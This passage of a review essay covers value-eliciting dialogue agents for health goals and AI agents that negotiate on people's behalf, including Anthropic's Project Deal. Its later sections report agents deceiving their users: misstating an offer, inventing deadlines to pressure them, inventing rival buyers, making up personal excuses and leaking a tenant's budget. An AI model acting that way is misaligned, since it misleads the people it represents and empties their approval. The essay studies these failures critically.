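Chen and colleagues conclude that focused questions are better at obtaining the information the agent is looking for. This is clearly true of social aspects, which appeared in 48 per cent of the new information after a direct question and in 6 per cent after the first why-question, but it is doubtful for values. If each participant answered every question, between 14 and 27 per cent of those who got why-questions mentioned a new value at some point, depending on how many did so more than once. That is about as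 many as with the direct question, and possibly more.

These figures suggest that an agent can't rely on one short conversation to discover the values behind a decision. They don't show that people lacked values or couldn't express them, since someone who repeated a value they had already mentioned would not count as giving new information. A similar count for multiple choice would mean little, because participants had to choose from a list of values.

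The free answers also contained a lot of useful information about participants' personal and external obstacles, preferences, obligations and beliefs, and about the practical and emotional consequences of what they did. Tielman's method could treat some of these as circumstances or norms, but others were too vague to use. If someone says they have no time, for example, the agent needs to know what is taking up the time and whether that could change.

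In about 15 per cent of the answers to the why-questions, participants misunderstood and explained why they had set their goal, not why they would fail to keep to it. The question "Why is it important to you?" can mean either. These answers could still be useful, because an activity often serves a further purpose. As Chen points out, a person may go to the gym to lose weight, build muscle or meet people. An agent that knew the purpose could suggest a better alternative when the gym was closed.

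Chen and colleagues also looked at which topics followed one another. For example, values made up 43 per cent of the topics that came after a social reason, compared with 29 per cent of those that came after a practical consequence. The researchers recommend starting with obstacles, moving on to preferences, consequences and obligations, and ending with values. This order seems natural and avoids opening with the questions that the focus groups disliked, but the evidence for it is weak. Few people gave a social reason in their first answer, so the 43 per cent comes from a handful of cases. Everyone also heard the same questions in the same order, which will have influenced what they talked about next.

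The researchers also propose combining the strategies. An agent could first offer multiple-choice options and then ask an open question, so that people could add whatever was missing. Nobody has compared this combination with the three strategies tested in the experiment.

### Passing the answers to health professionals

A doctor or lifestyle coach might also want to know why someone keeps missing a goal. In the thesis, Chen imagines a professional named Sarah who uses an exercise app and occasionally sees a health coach, who has no time to follow her from day to day. If Sarah tells the app that she skipped a run because she was stressed after work, the app could pass this on to the coach before their next appointment.

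Chen discussed such an intermediary with five healthcare experts, using type 2 diabetes care as the example. A storyboard showed an agent that asks patients about their goals and their reasons for not keeping to them, then summarises the answers for a professional. The experts thought it could save time in consultations, help patients prepare and make sensitive subjects easier to raise. They also saw a possible use in early diagnosis. They were concerned about privacy, data handling, the rigid structure of the dialogue and the risk that the agent's suggestions would go beyond what an AI system should decide in medical care.

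These are the opinions of only five experts about an imaginary system. Patients might also speak less freely if they knew their doctor would read their answers. Someone who admits to an app that he finds his diet pointless may not want to defend this at his next appointment. If the patient had not clearly agreed to the reports, they would raise the same problem of consent as an agent's messages to a relative.

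In a further experiment, Chen compared three ways of presenting a patient's answers to a third party:

- the original dialogue
- a list of summaries sorted into categories
- an interactive visual display called the 360° tool

Participants answered questions about the user's situation. The questions were based on a method for testing how well people understand what is happening around them. Chen also measured how long participants took and how useful they found each format.

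The original dialogue gave readers the most accurate understanding, but the list and the visual display were faster and easier to use. Chen considers the visual display a promising compromise because it gives an overview and keeps some of the story. The amount of material to read also affected how well people understood it.

A summary can lose important context. If a patient tells the agent that she missed her evening walk to stay with her feverish son, a list might record "family" as an obstacle. Her coach could then spend half an appointment on family conflicts, when she had only stayed home one night with a sick child. The full dialogue would prevent this mistake, but few doctors have time to read a month of conversations. A good display might show the categories first and let the doctor click through to read the patient's own words.

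Chen assumed for this experiment that the dialogues were accurate and complete. This allowed Chen to study the presentation separately, but a real coach would also have to notice misleading answers and missing information. The experiment measured how well people understood the information, not whether it led them to give better advice.

### From answers to a knowledge graph

The last part of the research was a prototype that connects the conversation to a user model. Chen calls it a proof of concept, and it again concerns diabetes care. It begins with a dialogue about the user's behaviour, circumstances and values. Another component automatically turns the answers into RDF triples, short statements in a standard format that each link two things by a relation. For instance, the program might break down "I'd rather go for a walk with my family than sit on an exercise bike" into statements like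 these:

- user – likes – walking with family
- user – dislikes – exercise bike

The statements form a user knowledge graph, a network that the program updates during the conversation. The graph also contains health data such as the user's weight and blood sugar. It is a Semantic User Model because a formal vocabulary defines which kinds of things and relations it can contain.

A second graph contains general medical knowledge about diabetes treatments and guidelines. The program compares the two graphs to find advice that is both medically sound and suitable for the user. If the medical guidelines recommend physical activity, for example, the program could suggest a walk with the family to this user and a gym session to someone else.

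Keeping the graphs separate seems a good idea, because the user can then correct what the program has stored about his family walks without being able to delete a medical guideline. But the program must still turn his sentences into accurate statements. If he says that he hates walking alone and the program stores that he dislikes walking, it will stop suggesting something he enjoys. It could show him each new statement and ask him to confirm it, but this would not catch every mistake, since Berka's travellers found such checks tedious and sometimes confirmed false entries.

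The prototype's dialogue follows fixed rules. Chen explains that the project started before large language models were widely used, and discusses them as a possible basis for later alignment dialogues. These models can sustain a free conversation without a designer writing every path through it, but they are hard to control, their workings are opaque, and they may answer similar questions in contradictory ways. Chen argues that the design work remains relevant because someone still has to decide what the agent should find out and how.

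A language model could help with some of the difficulties in the 2025 experiment. It could ask users who say they have no time what is taking it up, or detect that an answer is about the goal and not the lapse. The model's opacity would matter less if it only conducted the conversation and the program stored the results as statements the user could inspect. But more fluent questions won't necessarily be more welcome, since the people who felt judged in the focus groups had understood the agent well enough.

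Chen demonstrated the prototype to show that the parts can work together. Neither this demonstration nor the earlier studies followed people who used an agent for months. Nor did they measure whether a corrected user model came closer to a person's values, whether users followed the corrected advice, or whether they kept to their goals better. The 2025 participants each had one conversation, about one expected lapse, and never found out what the agent would have advised next.

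Months of use could change how people feel about the dialogue. A user may not mind explaining one missed run, but the thirtieth explanation could be as irritating as the pushy agent in the focus groups' last scenario. The agent might also have learned enough by then to ask less often. A fair test would compare the dialogue with something much simpler, such as the button one participant wanted for cancelling that day's workout. If people with the button kept to their goals equally well, asking users about their values every time they skipped a workout would be hard to justify.

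## Agents that negotiate in a person's place (2017–2026)

The father in the invented job negotiation could have ignored the Pocket Negotiator's bad suggestion, but an agent negotiating in his place with the same misstated weights would have sent the offer itself. If he had authorised it to conclude a deal and the firm had accepted, he would be committed to working five days.

He might also never find out that the firm would rather have given him four days at €3,500.

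*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that a firm can use agents to bargain with suppliers it could not afford to negotiate with individually. Any systematic error then affects all those contracts, as does any gain.

### What stood in the way in 2017

In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Tim Baarslag, Kaisers, Jonker and two colleagues asked why so few people used agents to negotiate for them. They thought agents still could not handle even the renewal of an energy or mobile phone contract. Baarslag, who had worked on bidding strategies for the Pocket Negotiator, was by then at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam.

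They argued that an agent must be able to work without help, choose its own way of reaching a goal and still cooperate closely with its user. Existing programs did not combine these abilities. A program that places a last-second bid on eBay runs by itself but follows a fixed rule. The agents in research competitions choose their own tactics, but someone specifies the preferences for them beforehand. Negotiation support systems work closely with users but leave the decisions to them. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2022) named a book chapter after the three abilities, *Self-sufficient, Self-directed, and Interdependent Negotiation Systems*.

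One of the three challenges named in the 2017 paper is learning enough about the user and the subject of the negotiation. People soon tire of questions, so the researchers wanted agents to ask fewer beforehand and more during the negotiation, when it is clearer which answers matter. Most users also can't describe the issues and options themselves. The researchers expected this to become a job for experts, such as estate agents who would advise house-buying programs.

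Baarslag and colleagues cite research by Curhan, who found that people judge an agreement by its terms and also by whether they lost face, whether the other side listened and whether the relationship will last. The Pocket Negotiator's formula scores only the terms of the contract, even when the list of issues is complete. It would give the same score to a father who got his four-day week by threatening his future boss as to one who got it amicably.

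Another challenge is trust. Users hesitate to give up control unless they understand what the agent might do, but an agent that reasons better than its user is hard to explain. Baarslag and colleagues suggested telling users the range of possible results, much as Uber gives price limits for a ride. Users could also state which methods the agent may use, and the agent could hand difficult decisions back to them. The agent should be harder for the opponent to predict than for the user, because an opponent who can predict it could exploit it.

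The last challenge is that an agent negotiating for someone over several months may keep pursuing wishes the person no longer has. But repeated negotiations also make new deals possible. For example, a household that needs electricity tonight and has nothing to offer in return could promise its neighbour some next week.

### When another question is worth asking

Every question costs the user some time and patience. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, compare this cost with how much the answer would improve the expected deal. In simplified notation, the value of a question q is

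V(q) = P(r₁)B(r₁) + P(r₂)B(r₂) + … − B₀

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible answers, and P(r₁) is the probability of r₁. B₀ is the utility the agent can expect now if it makes its offers in the best order, and B(r₁) is what it can expect after hearing r₁. If c(q) is the utility lost by bothering the user, the agent should ask only when V(q) is greater than c(q). If several questions qualify, it should choose the one with the largest V(q) − c(q).

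In one example, an agent trades electricity with the neighbours on behalf of a woman named Alice. It can offer a neighbour part of her battery's capacity now or some energy in a quarter of an hour, but not both. The agent knows what the battery deal is worth to her. The utility of the later deal depends on the weather and her own electricity use, so the agent knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75.

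Baarslag and Kaisers do not specify the other numbers. Suppose the battery deal is worth 0.7, and the neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it and a 50 per cent chance of accepting the later deal. If he rejects one, the agent can still propose the other, and failing to reach a deal is worth 0. The agent does best by starting with the later deal, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.655.

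The agent could first ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 to her. It considers both answers equally likely.

| Alice's answer | Average value of the later deal | Best first offer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 0.75 | Later deal | 0.655 |
| Yes | 0.875 | Later deal | 0.7175 |
| No | 0.625 | Battery deal | 0.6225 |

The average after asking is 0.67, so the question is worth 0.67 − 0.655 = 0.015. The agent should ask only if the bother of interrupting Alice counts for less than that. If the battery deal were worth just 0.6, the question would have no value, because the agent would start with the later deal whatever she answered. Her answer would still make the user model more accurate, which might help in a future negotiation, but the formula covers only the current one.

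The calculation also covers only the next question, because evaluating every possible series would take far too long. It can therefore rule out a question that is useless by itself but would have led to a valuable second one.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule on three small simulated negotiations, with 258 possible questions. It did better than a rule designed only to halve the agent's uncertainty with each question, which wasted questions on deals that were unlikely to happen. It also did significantly better than asking nothing, as long as each question reduced utility by less than 6 per cent of the highest possible value.

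In an earlier paper, *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) imagine an agent that buys software for Alice. Each question it asks her lowers her utility by 0.2. A supplier has offered one package that could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her and another worth between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent could also propose a third package, worth between 0.8 and 0.9, which the supplier would accept half the time. Having no software is worth 0.2 to her.

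Under their rule, the agent first asks about the riskiest package, because a good answer would make further questions unnecessary. If Alice values it at 0.325 or less, the agent asks about the third package and then proposes it. On average this gives her about 0.35 after subtracting the utility lost to the questions. But if the agent proposed the third package without asking anything, she could expect 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525. The rule excludes this because the agent may send only offers whose exact value it knows, a precaution against deals that are worse than no deal. The third package can't be worse than no deal, so here the precaution only reduces Alice's utility. The 2017 model lets the agent propose deals whose value it has only estimated.

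Other researchers also studied how agents can negotiate with incomplete knowledge of their users' preferences. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 international competition that gave each agent a partial ranking of possible deals and penalised it for asking its user further questions. In *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024) looked for the series of questions that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty.

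Both of Baarslag's experiments used simulated users that answered truthfully and precisely. A real person could hardly say whether a deal was worth more than 0.75 to them and, as Pommeranz pointed out, might form their opinion while answering. How much a question bothers the user is just as hard to determine, and Baarslag and Kaisers left measuring it to future research.

### A marketplace run by agents

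Many people seem reluctant to give up the control that delegating a whole negotiation requires. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people strongly preferred AI assistance to full AI control, and trust was the factor most closely associated with willingness to delegate. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how people weigh the quality of a decision against the effort they save.

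In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, volunteered to let Claude negotiate for them for a week, buying and selling personal belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted advertisements, haggled in the company's chat program, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

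The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees exchanged the goods and rated the deals as fair on the whole, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The setting was favourable because the participants worked for the company that made the agents and traded with colleagues. Anthropic calls it a pilot with self-selected participants and says it does not recommend using agents without any human involvement in the real world.

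Some of the difficulties that Baarslag and colleagues described had become much smaller. No expert had to list the issues and options for secondhand bicycles or paintings, and two agents even arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. Participants could also express wishes that the Pocket Negotiator's sliders could not represent. One, called Mark in the report, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Another wanted his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so at length.

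But a short interview still left gaps. One man's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. It had evidently understood his taste but didn't know, or didn't consider, what he already had. He could have told it in a few seconds if it had asked before buying. By Baarslag and Kaisers' reasoning, the question would have been worth asking because a likely answer would have changed the agent's decision.

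It is also harder to check how such an agent makes its trade-offs. The father could open the Pocket Negotiator and find the setting he had misstated. Claude's instructions were readable but contained no weights, so a participant could not look up how much money the agent would give up to keep a colleague happy.

### Whether people noticed worse deals

Anthropic ran the market four times and used only one run for the actual exchange. In two of the other runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, which was then the company's most capable model. Nobody knew which agent they had.

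People with the stronger agent completed about two more deals on average. The stronger agent earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, compared with a typical item price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. The experiment could assign agents at random but could not randomize which sales took place, so these price differences may partly reflect which deals each agent pursued.

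Participants then compared their purchases and sales from all four runs. Of the 28 who had each agent once in the two mixed runs, 17 preferred the stronger agent's result and 11 the weaker one's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also rated individual deals as about equally fair with either agent (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, midpoint 4).

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence. A group of 28 is too small to rule out that most people can tell the difference. Someone may also have ranked the weaker agent's run higher because it found a book he really wanted, even if he paid $2 too much. In that case, he missed nothing important to him. But these participants could compare four results, while a normal user would see only one and be even less likely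 to spot a poor deal.

Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave them did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with an earlier study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that an agent's results do depend on people's characteristics and how they instruct it. We also can't tell from the prices whether Mark got what he wanted. If his agent had got an extra $10 from a colleague, that would count as a success in the statistics, whether or not he wanted it.

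### What the agent tells each side

One safeguard is for the agent to consult the user during the negotiation and ask for approval at the end. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight language models, using seven games that included selling a used car and dividing camping supplies. In one version, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In the other, it had to ask the user, played by another language model, for these preferences and get consent to the final deal.

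Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain was 7 per cent when the user took part only in the opening conversation, and it disappeared when the user gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you". This supports the idea that asking questions during a negotiation can be worthwhile, at least when the user always answers. But there was no significant gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods without knowing how the other side valued them. Success in those games, as in the father's job negotiation, depends on finding trades that suit both sides.

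When agents consulted their users, they also misled them or put unjustified pressure on them in 14.3 per cent of the games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Similar behaviour towards the other side roughly doubled when a user was present. This behaviour made no difference to how good the deals were, and it occurred even with users who gave only neutral replies, so those users can't have provoked it by demanding better results. A language model identified these cases from the transcripts, so the figures depend on its judgement.

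The users in this experiment could not read the agents' messages to each other, so their approval was only as reliable as the agent's report. A user who approves an offer of $48 believing it is $52 hasn't really agreed to it. Showing the user the actual offer beside the agent's summary would prevent this deception, but it wouldn't reveal a better deal that the agent had failed to propose.

An agent can also tell the other side too much. In a test described in *Loyal Agents* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 revealed a tenant's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. A landlord who knows the most a tenant can pay has little reason to ask for less. *Loyal Agents* acknowledges that training an agent to keep secrets is also risky, because some information is necessary for a deal. The father's agent should conceal the lowest salary he would accept, but it has to mention that he wants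 a four-day week.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tried to make agents more loyal by giving them seven ranked rules derived from more than 50 failed conversations. With these rules, Claude Sonnet still had a harm rate of 19.4 per cent. Nine of the 13 models tested stayed at or below 20 per cent. Few people would keep a human representative who failed them that often, although the tests used difficult counterparties and everyday failure rates could be lower.

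In 2017, Baarslag and colleagues wondered whether agents should be allowed to lie for their users, as human lawyers to some extent may. They thought users should take responsibility for the goals and principles they give an agent, and so need to understand what it does. Holding users responsible seems fair if a seller tells his agent to invent a rival buyer, but less so if the agent invents one unprompted, as happened in one of Pan's games. The agents in Anthropic's market also made up personal details, and one excused a late reply by claiming to have just moved house. Anthropic says that policies and laws for agents that make deals on people's behalf don't exist yet.

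### Negotiating for the same person over time

Language models have done less to solve the problem of users' changing wishes. Anthropic's participants gave their instructions once, for a market that lasted a week. Instructions given once may be enough for selling a bicycle, but an agent that renews the father's phone contract every year could still be acting on what he said when his children were small. Baarslag and colleagues proposed that such an agent check its user model with the user whenever the expected benefit is greater than the bother. A language model can phrase these questions well, but it still has to decide when to ask them.

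Representing someone over the long term also involves keeping promises and dealing with several people at once. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) lists honouring commitments and updating shared plans among a personal delegate's duties, and reports failures when agents try to turn private goals into joint action through conversation. Baarslag (2024), in *Multi-deal Negotiation*, calls for methods that let an agent make several partial deals with different partners and weigh them against each other. Anthropic's agents faced a simple version of this task, since each had $100 for everything its user wanted. An agent that spends $60 on the first decent bicycle may have too little left when a better one appears the next day.

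Reputation also matters more over time. Mark would keep working with the people his agent bargained with, and they might hold its behaviour against him. If he sells to them again next year, how the agent treated them could affect the price, even if this year's deals all looked good.
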